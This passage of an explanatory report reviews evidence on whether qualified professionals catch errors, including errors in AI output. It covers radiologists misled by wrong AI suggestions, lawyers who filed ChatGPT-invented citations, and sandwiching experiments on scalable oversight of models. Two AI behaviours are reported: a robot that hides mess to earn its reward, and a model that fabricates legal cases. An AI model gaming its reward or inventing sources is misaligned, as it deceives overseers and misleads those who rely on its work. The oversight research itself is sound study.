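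Colleagues' opinions may not help much either. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings did not predict actual performance well. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar exercise with 76 participants, in which people with the title "Dr" or "Prof" were not clearly more accurate than the others. Both exercises tested how well people estimate facts, which is a different skill from finding errors in someone else's work.

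### Examination scores and patient deaths

The best evidence that formal assessment predicts performance comes from American hospitals. After supervised training in internal medicine, doctors usually take a certification exam set by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM). *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors with the outcomes of 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The analysis adjusted for differences in hospitals, patients and the doctors' years of experience.

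Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%). They were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. Since about 3.5% of all patients died in the first week, an 8% reduction means roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. By 30 days, the difference in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, and there was no significant difference in readmissions.

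Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings doctors received from their training programmes at the end of residency. Doctors with high ratings had no better patient outcomes than doctors with low ratings, even when the rating was for medical knowledge.

A second study (summarised in ABIM, 2025) used a newer, open-book assessment that doctors take in quarterly instalments. The study covered more than 4,000 doctors and 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter again had 8% lower seven-day mortality, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays.

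ABIM writes the examination, so it has an interest in these results, and it employs some of the first study's researchers, including Gray (Medical Xpress, 2024). Neither study was a randomised experiment, so doctors with high scores may have had healthier patients in ways that the adjustments missed. But if hospitals were giving easier cases to promising doctors, one would expect highly rated doctors to have better results too, and they did not.

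### Scores and pass marks

These results are compatible with the poor performance of qualified reviewers, because a certificate records only that someone passed an examination, not how well they scored. If the pass mark is 60, doctors who score 61 and 95 receive the same certificate. Gray and colleagues found a difference between high and low scorers, but a law that requires only a certificate does not distinguish between them.

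Patient survival also depends on much more than spotting errors. A doctor can save lives by choosing the right antibiotic or calling in a specialist early, and still be poor at finding errors in a document someone else wrote. The hospital studies therefore support the value of subject knowledge for care in general, but only indirectly support the idea that it helps people catch errors.

Small studies can also miss real benefits. An 8% difference in a rare outcome matters to patients, but researchers needed data from hundreds of thousands of hospital stays to detect it clearly. They would not detect a benefit of similar size in a study of 30 developers.

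### Range restriction

Nearly all the people in these studies had already passed some kind of selection. When everyone in a sample is similar in some trait, it provides little evidence of how much that trait matters, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose people without a licence find one of ten planted errors on average and people with a licence find three. Researchers recruit only licensed people and compare those with under ten years' experience, who find 2.9, with the rest, who find 3.1. They would correctly report that licensed people miss 70% of the errors and that experience makes almost no difference. But without testing unlicensed people, they could not discover that licensed people find three times as many errors.

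Range restriction can also hide the value of knowledge within the licensed group. If knowledge and detection ability have a correlation of r in the whole population, and knowledge varies only u times as much among licensed people as in that population, the correlation among licensed people will be:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes that detection ability rises linearly with knowledge and that detection ability varies equally among people with the same knowledge, whatever their level of knowledge. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, r′ is 0.22. Knowledge would account for 36% of the variation in detection ability in the whole population (0.6²) but about 5% among licensed people (0.22²).

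Callaham and Tercier studied a narrowed sample of reviewers. The journal stopped using reviewers who regularly scored 1 or 2, and only 189 of the 2,856 reviews, about 7%, received such a score. By the time the researchers looked for the effects of training, the journal had already dropped many of the reviewers whose work might have shown a lack of it.

The weak results for rank and experience therefore do not prove that a licence is useless. Excluding people with no relevant training could still do a lot of good, though these studies cannot show that it does. But the narrow comparison is the relevant one for a hospital deciding which of its own doctors to put in charge of checking, because they all hold a licence.

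### Regular cues and feedback

Experience does produce skill in some kinds of work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. They set out to find where they disagreed about this and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment contains regular cues to what is going on and they have enough opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

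Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. Sick babies show real signs, and nurses who suspect an infection soon find out whether they were right. Stock traders can have just as much experience, but Kahneman and Klein doubt their intuitions about individual shares, because a share's price should already reflect any public information that would help predict it.

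Peer reviewers probably meet the first condition for some errors, since a badly randomised trial often leaves traces in the methods section. They seldom meet the second. A reviewer who wrongly criticises a paper may receive an indignant reply, but one who overlooks biased randomisation will usually hear nothing, and the paper's publication can even seem to confirm that the reviewer was right to approve it. After twenty years, a reviewer could have become faster and more confident without getting any better at finding errors. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor indication of accuracy, because skilled and mistaken intuitions feel the same.

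They also argue that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, hold a single credential that covers both checking accounts receivable (the money customers owe a company) and recognising signs of fraud, but they may be good at the first and much worse at the second.

This theory is about intuition, so it applies mainly to the moment when an overseer suspects that something is wrong. Verification can work without intuition. Anyone who recalculates every difference in a table will find the −29.3 that should be −7, even if they have never received feedback on their work.

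*The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* describes experts who graded a dried fruit used in Chinese medicine, relying mainly on easily visible cues such as its size, pulp and colour. Those with longer careers were more accurate, while educational background made no detectable difference. However, the researchers also call their measure of accuracy "reproducibility", so it may show only how consistently graders repeated their answers, whether or not those answers were right.

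### Shanteau's criteria: discrimination and consistency

The psychologists James Shanteau and David Weiss proposed judging experts by their performance instead of their credentials or reputation. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) explains that an expert should respond differently to different cases (discrimination) and similarly to the same case when it is repeated (consistency). Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency. A researcher presents each case at least twice, then divides the variance in answers between cases by the variance between repeated answers to the same case.

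An editor could send three disguised papers to three reviewers, wait until the reviewers have forgotten them, and send them again. The reviewers would mark each paper out of ten.

| Paper | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9, then 8 | 7, then 3 | 3, then 2 |
| Some flaws | 6, then 5 | 4, then 6 | 6, then 5 |
| Fatally flawed | 3, then 2 | 8, then 5 | 9, then 8 |
| Index | 36 | 0.3 | 36 |

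The index gives a low score to Reviewer B, whose marks depend more on the day than on the paper. B could have an excellent CV, and nobody has to know which paper is sound to calculate the score. But Reviewer C, who gets everything backwards, scores as well as Reviewer A. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is necessary for expertise but does not guarantee it. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* makes a similar point about an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars.

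Weiss and colleagues tested the index on two tasks with known answers. The correlation between people's rankings on the index and their rankings by accuracy was 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. These are moderate correlations from very small samples, so the index is a rough substitute for knowing the right answers. Researchers who plant the errors themselves don't need it, because they can measure detection and false alarm rates directly. It is more useful for judgments that nobody can check for years, such as a prognosis, where researchers can at least use it to identify people who contradict themselves.

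## Do qualified professionals catch the errors of AI systems?

Professionals often miss errors in AI output, even in their own field. In some experiments with radiologists, more training or experience greatly reduced the damage from these errors. In others it made no measurable difference, partly because the researchers measured a different effect.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a scale called BI-RADS, where higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested category for each, presented as the work of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

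When the suggestion was correct, experience made little difference, with inexperienced radiologists grading 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

These percentages give a rough estimate of d′ if departing from a suggestion counts as flagging it. Very experienced radiologists departed from 17.7% of the correct suggestions and at least 45.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.8. The 45.5% and the 0.8 are minimums because some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists departed from 20.3% of the correct suggestions and at least 19.8% of the wrong ones, so they may have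 had no ability to tell the two apart.

A hospital could easily overlook this difference. If the system were wrong in 2% of cases and the radiologists behaved as they did in the experiment, the inexperienced group would grade 78.5% of all mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 81.6%. The groups would differ by only about three points overall, despite differing by nearly 26 points on the cases where the system was wrong.

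According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare the results with how radiologists perform without AI. This is a serious weakness, because if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be difficult ones, part of the drop came from their difficulty rather than the bad advice.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small eye-tracking experiment by a team at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers reviewed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the tool. The readers' eyes also rested on these images slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods with the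 tool.

False alarms from the tool did no such harm. The tool had marked something in 14 cases without cancer, and the median reader correctly cleared 21% of these cases alone and 39% with the tool. One possible reason is that the tool gave each mark a suspicion score, and a low score could be reassuring. On one normal mammogram, where the highest of three scores was 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without the tool and two did with it. Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall patients, which would lower both detection and false alarms. Practice may also have helped, since everyone used the tool in the second round.

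In automation bias terms, the readers made more omission errors but not more commission errors. An overseer can recheck what the tool marks, but to find a cancer the tool missed, the overseer has to search the whole image as if the tool were not there.

### An experiment in which training protected almost completely

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, doctors training to be specialists. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. Each resident read 15 written case descriptions, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80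 percentage points away from it. No resident saw both versions of a case.

The table compares the residents' choices with the grades in the mammogram experiment.

| Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
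| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |

Wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents. Their odds of making an error by following the AI were less than a tenth of the early-stage residents' odds (odds ratio 0.09). The difference was largest for malignant cases, where misleading estimates cut the early-stage residents' correct choices from 92% to 48%, while the advanced residents' rose from 88% to 96%.

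The difference in tasks probably explains most of the conflict, since residents who had not finished their training are unlikely to be harder to mislead than very experienced radiologists. The residents read a description of the findings, so someone else had already examined the image. A reader who knows that an irregular mass with spiky edges is a bad sign can immediately see that a low risk estimate is wrong. On a real mammogram, the reader first has to find the mass and judge its edges, and a wrong suggestion can interfere with both. The errors in the written cases were also large, and the residents answered an online form without supervision, so they could have taken their time or looked something up.

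The experiment also cannot show whether experience or subject knowledge explains the advanced residents' advantage, because they had both spent more years in training and worked in breast radiology. With ten people in each group, a few unusually good or bad residents could have changed the figures noticeably.

### Who benefits from AI help?

The largest of these experiments found no effect of experience, but it measured a different outcome. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. For each of 15 diagnostic tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung, the radiologists estimated the probability that the finding was present. The researchers then calculated how much closer each radiologist's estimates came to a reference answer with the AI's help.

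The change in performance varied widely between radiologists, and some got worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict the change, either separately or in combination.

This outcome is the change in accuracy over all cases, which does not measure how well a radiologist catches the AI's errors. A radiologist who ignored the AI completely would show a change of zero. So would one who always followed it and gained as much from its good answers as they lost from its bad ones, even though the first would never be misled by the AI's errors and the second would catch none of them.

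Serious AI errors were also rare in this experiment. The AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer for 176,130 of the radiologists' estimates, and its help reduced their error on those by 0.7 points on average. The AI was more than 80 points off for only 371 estimates, and its help increased the radiologists' error on those by 16.8 points. Experienced radiologists could have been much better at rejecting these wrong predictions without any visible effect on their average.

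Yu, Moehring and colleagues also found that weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI than stronger ones, contrary to a common assumption. They note that a radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases alone will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without AI. When the researchers measured unaided skill and improvement on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. When they used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship between skill and improvement was no longer significant.

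Skill still mattered for the final result, since the radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally more accurate with AI too. Working alone, individual radiologists detected from 20.0% to 92.7% of abnormalities. The researchers recommend that hospitals measure how each radiologist responds to an AI system, under realistic conditions, before deciding who should use it.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists, both generalists and subspecialists, 20 cases to diagnose. One group worked alone, and the others saw answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked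 alone. They also did better than those who saw the list, both among general radiologists and among subspecialists working on cases in their own field.

The form of GPT-4's answer seemed to affect how often radiologists shared its mistakes. When its leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The figure was about 30% for those who saw its reasoning and 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. However, the groups did not all face the same errors, because GPT-4's mistakes varied with the form of its answer. When the researchers looked only at cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in all forms or wrong in all forms, the advantage of seeing the reasoning was no longer significant. They did not report separately how often subspecialists and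 general radiologists followed wrong advice, so the results do not show which group was better at catching errors.

In another experiment, seeing an AI's reasoning did not help doctors recover from its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 hospital doctors, from recent graduates of residency to consultant haematologists, to diagnose rare blood diseases. The doctors answered first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from an AI model, and finally after seeing its reasoning. The less experienced doctors did much worse than the specialists when working alone, but after seeing the suggestions the groups did not differ significantly.

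When the AI's list left out the right disease, the doctors' answers rarely improved and sometimes got worse, even after they had seen the reasoning. Part of this was inevitable, because a list without the right disease gives doctors no new reason to think of it. The estimated effect is also extremely imprecise (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to 5,868). Still, the result should worry a hospital that hopes to replace consultants with junior doctors who use AI, because the two groups may look equally good as long as the right disease is on the list.

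### Physicians with AI-literacy training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 physicians who were better prepared than most overseers are likely to be. All had a medical degree, were registered to practise in Pakistan, and had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

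Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps.

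Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

The second group's figures include three cases with good advice, so the effect of the errors was probably larger than the overall gap. If these physicians did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they got about 62% of the other three right, which means they overcame or ignored the bad advice more than half the time.

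The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the 20 hours of training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap could come from the loss of good advice rather than from automation bias. A physician who noticed and ignored a wrong recommendation would still have had less help than one who received a correct recommendation. The trial does show that a medical licence and a fairly long AI course are not enough to make bad advice harmless.

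### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured detection more directly. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pace. Twelve people with a degree and teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, recorded how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and their analysis covered 26 of these planted errors. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

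The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. That is a d′ of about 1.1, lower than the 1.9 of the hypothetical overseer of medical summaries. They caught 55% of the errors off by four points and 29% of those off by two. They caught excessive praise somewhat more often than excessive criticism (51% compared with 40%).

The raters seldom changed their own scores. They revised them in 21% of cases when the AI score contained a planted error, and in 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But the raters had already scored the videos before they saw the AI's assessment, so those who thought the AI was wrong had every reason to keep their own scores. Leaving a score unchanged was therefore not usually a failure to act.

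Scoring the videos before seeing the AI's scores may even have protected the raters. After seeing a planted error, they moved towards the wrong score in only about 11 of 312 instances, or 17% of the revisions they made. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists saw the suggested category before committing to their own. This comparison can only suggest an explanation, though, because the EduPanel experiment had no group that saw the AI's scores first, and scoring a video is very different from reading a mammogram.

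The breast-imaging residents are a clearer example of people failing to act on the right answer. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, those who had put the case in the correct category still chose the action that matched the AI's mistake 19.4% of the time. They had apparently understood the findings but followed the AI when choosing what to do about them.

One of the teaching videos also shows that a degree guarantees little outside its own subject. The video covered meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. EduPanel found the error, but all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge it.

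### Does expertise reduce the harm or remove it?

The experiments mostly support the view that expertise reduces the harm from AI errors. When the AI suggested a wrong grade, the very experienced radiologists still gave the right one more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and the advanced residents were almost unaffected. The chest X-ray study does not contradict this, because its average mainly covered cases where the AI was roughly right.

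But the same very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The residents' near immunity is the exception, and it comes from 20 trainees who reviewed written cases with large errors. They saw no images, so their result is weak evidence that specialists would provide similar protection when reading real ones.

Expertise probably helps most when the overseer knows the specific task and can see evidence that contradicts the AI. That would explain why a breast-imaging rotation might help more than a general medical licence, and why even specialists miss cancers when nothing in a tool's output prompts them to look. None of these experiments included people without relevant training, so range restriction applies here too, and a licence could help more than the differences between licensed doctors suggest.

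The size of the harm is much less certain than its existence. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. The AI advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In the main part of the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and in one arm of the ChatGPT trial, half of the advice was wrong. If errors were rarer, fewer patients would be harmed, though overseers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

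Professionals can also miss most of an AI system's errors and still do better with it than without it. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening. The AI presumably missed some cancers that a radiologist working alone would have found, but radiologists using it found enough additional cancers to more than make up for those. This is a good argument for using the AI, but it does not show that the radiologists were good at catching its errors.

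### Lawyers and fabricated citations

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers who had filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches in Paris, has since built a database of such incidents. It covers court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false content, usually fake citations, but not every fake citation or every use of AI in court. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

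Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives nearly the same split for June. The classification contains a few mistakes. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, checked 117 earlier entries for US legal professionals and found that two involved people representing themselves.

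The database cannot show whether lawyers are more careful than people who represent themselves, because nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI. If lawyers had submitted 500,000 such filings and self-represented people 50,000, the known failures would amount to about one in 850 filings by lawyers and one in 56 by self-represented people. If the two totals were reversed, the rates would be about one in 85 for lawyers and one in 565 for self-represented people.

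The database also omits invented cases that lawyers found and deleted from their drafts, and fake citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed, because court decisions don't record either. The entries prove that a licence does not guarantee that a lawyer will check, but they don't show what share of errors lawyers catch.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered, and that the main cause of the decline was better AI models and tools. If so, the number could keep falling without lawyers checking their work any more carefully.

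Most of these lawyers could almost certainly have found the errors if they had looked. Checking whether a case exists does not require a law degree. Hicks describes a free tool that takes a citation and leads the user to the case if it can find one. Lawyers who file invented cases have usually not tried to read them, unlike a radiologist who misses a faint tumour despite looking carefully. In the Manhattan case, the judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance".

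More legal knowledge would do little to help such lawyers. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they could easily have gained epistemic access but lacked self-control or fitting intentions. According to Vaquill's summary of the disciplinary case, a Colorado lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing but did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern.

Other legal errors do require a lawyer's competence. Hicks lists several that a simple search for the case will not reveal:

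- a real case that does not support the point, which takes a careful reading of the case;
- a real case that a later court has overturned, which takes a specialised database that tracks the status of decisions;
- a weak argument or an unnecessary concession, which takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

The last kind is closest to the subtle errors in the medical experiments. An AI-written brief can read well and cite every source correctly but still omit the client's best argument. Courts have little reason to comment on an argument that nobody made, so few of these errors are likely to appear in Charlotin's database.

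## Can people who know less than a model supervise it? The sandwiching experiments

The radiologists and lawyers described so far had trained in the subject they were checking. AI safety researchers have tested whether people without that training can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In the first such experiment, people who could question a model did better than the model alone. In two later experiments, participants did no better than if they had accepted all of the model's answers.

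### From a shortage of time to a shortage of knowledge

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, though the term first referred to a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot learning to clean an office. Its developers would ideally reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training attempt. They have to rely on a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under the rug then earns the same reward as one that cleans it up. The paper suggests combining a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, so that the robot can learn when the quick checks are reliable.

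The user in this example can recognise a clean office and only lacks the time to look. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Extra time may not be enough to supervise such systems. Someone who has never studied chemistry could spend all afternoon on an AI-written plan for making a drug and still not notice that one step would fail.

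*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

### How a sandwiching experiment works

If a model knows more than anyone available, nobody can tell whether its supervisors have succeeded. To get around this problem, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed in 2021 that researchers study a model that is better at a task than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model, and the more capable group checks the result. Cotra called the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

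Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with an example of Cotra's about medical advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 had learned from far more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from outdated studies and uninformed posts on social media. An experiment would go like this:

1. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they may not ask a clinician or read the medical literature.
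2. They revise their approach until they are convinced that the advice is reliable.
3. Clinicians then judge the advice and compare it with that of a model they have supervised themselves.
4. The researchers improve the method and start again.

The non-experts' attempts form the "inner loop", and the clinicians' verdict and the redesign form the "outer loop". Nobody could run the outer loop with a sufficiently capable model, so the aim is a method reliable enough for non-experts to succeed in the inner loop on the first attempt.

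An "expert" in this design is someone with all the skills and knowledge needed to judge the task, whose answer is used as the standard for correctness. The expert doesn't need a licence. For that one line of the discharge summary, the expert could be the patient who has taken methotrexate every Tuesday for ten years, but not a surgeon who would have approved the line.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests how well people understand short stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers allowed five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story.

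Five people, recruited through the data-labelling company Surge AI, worked on each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a language model and then others without it. They could question the model however they liked and restart the conversation to stop its earlier answers from influencing it. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
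|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result on both tasks. Participants found it useful to ask the model for individual facts before asking the whole question, and to ask about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

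No experts took part. An answer key took their place, and the figures in the bottom row come from earlier publications. The MMLU figure is a guess at how a committee of experts would perform. The QuALITY figure comes from people who read without the time limit, so experts and non-experts on that task differed only in how much time they had to read a story.

The researchers also used measured performance to decide who counted as a non-expert. They left out one participant from each task who did far better alone than the other four (84% compared with 57% on MMLU, and 89% compared with 49% on QuALITY) and better than the model. This follows from the design, which needs participants who know less than the model. But it leaves only four people per task, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it removes people whom the model might have failed to help.

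The participants' confidence is more worrying. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% when they worked alone to 80% when they used the model. Their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum, on 84 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. In a full sandwiching experiment, the non-experts stop when they are convinced the model is reliable, so overconfident ones would stop too early.

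### Catching errors or already knowing the answers?

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations and found that longer ones were associated with worse results on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a second set of data from Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

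That strategy can produce a large gain without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, and a model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Alone, the person scores 55% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25). If they answer what they know and accept the model's answer to everything else, they score 76% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Those figures are close to the MMLU results, although this person never examines anything the model wrote. The strategy would not beat the model alone if the model knew everything the person knew, because the person's own answers would add nothing.

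The length of the conversations does not prove that this happened, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they also get wrong more often. The explanation also does not fit QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants could not already have known what happened in an unfamiliar story, but they could look up the model's quotations in the text to catch errors.

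### Two arguments instead of one

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions where most people's existing knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

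Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned the model. They knew it was usually but not always right, and their instructions drew on habits that had worked for Bowman's participants. They could not use the web. Half also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option, before questioning it.

Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone had scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 earlier experiments, which showed a similar pattern. People working with AI generally did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

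The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well people detected the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. If departing from the model's original answer counts as flagging it, they detected about 38% of the errors. The overall score implies that they also departed from about 18% of the model's correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The teachers who checked EduPanel's scores reached a d′ of about 1.1, but they were judging a kind of work they had done themselves.

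The 38% figure overstates how often participants caught the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 conversations, the model supported the right option when the participant asked, so there was little left to catch. In 12 others, the participant had apparently entered the wrong answer by mistake, had looked the question up, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 conversations, about 21% of the model's errors, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its replies.

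The participants' questions still helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong, so they moved towards the model in both cases.

Reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The benefit when the model was wrong is plausible, because an argument for the other option gives a person a specific reason to doubt the first answer, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities on average, because they were less willing to trust a model that was usually right. Debate between AI systems builds on the idea of presenting both sides by having two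 models argue with each other.

The participants also took tests of numeracy and reasoning. Numeracy correlated with accuracy on the main task at 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people. Skill at judging simple logical arguments correlated at 0.15, and a set of trick questions and a logic puzzle had no significant relationship with accuracy. Neither numeracy nor skill at judging arguments predicted the results in the fuller statistical models. An employer could not have used these tests to pick out the best overseers. However, a score out of four is a very noisy measure of ability, which would hide part of any real relationship.

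### Confirmation bias

Participants in the first study spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no independent source. Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more time and access to independent sources. They hired 106 UK freelancers who had done well in a trial task and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban.

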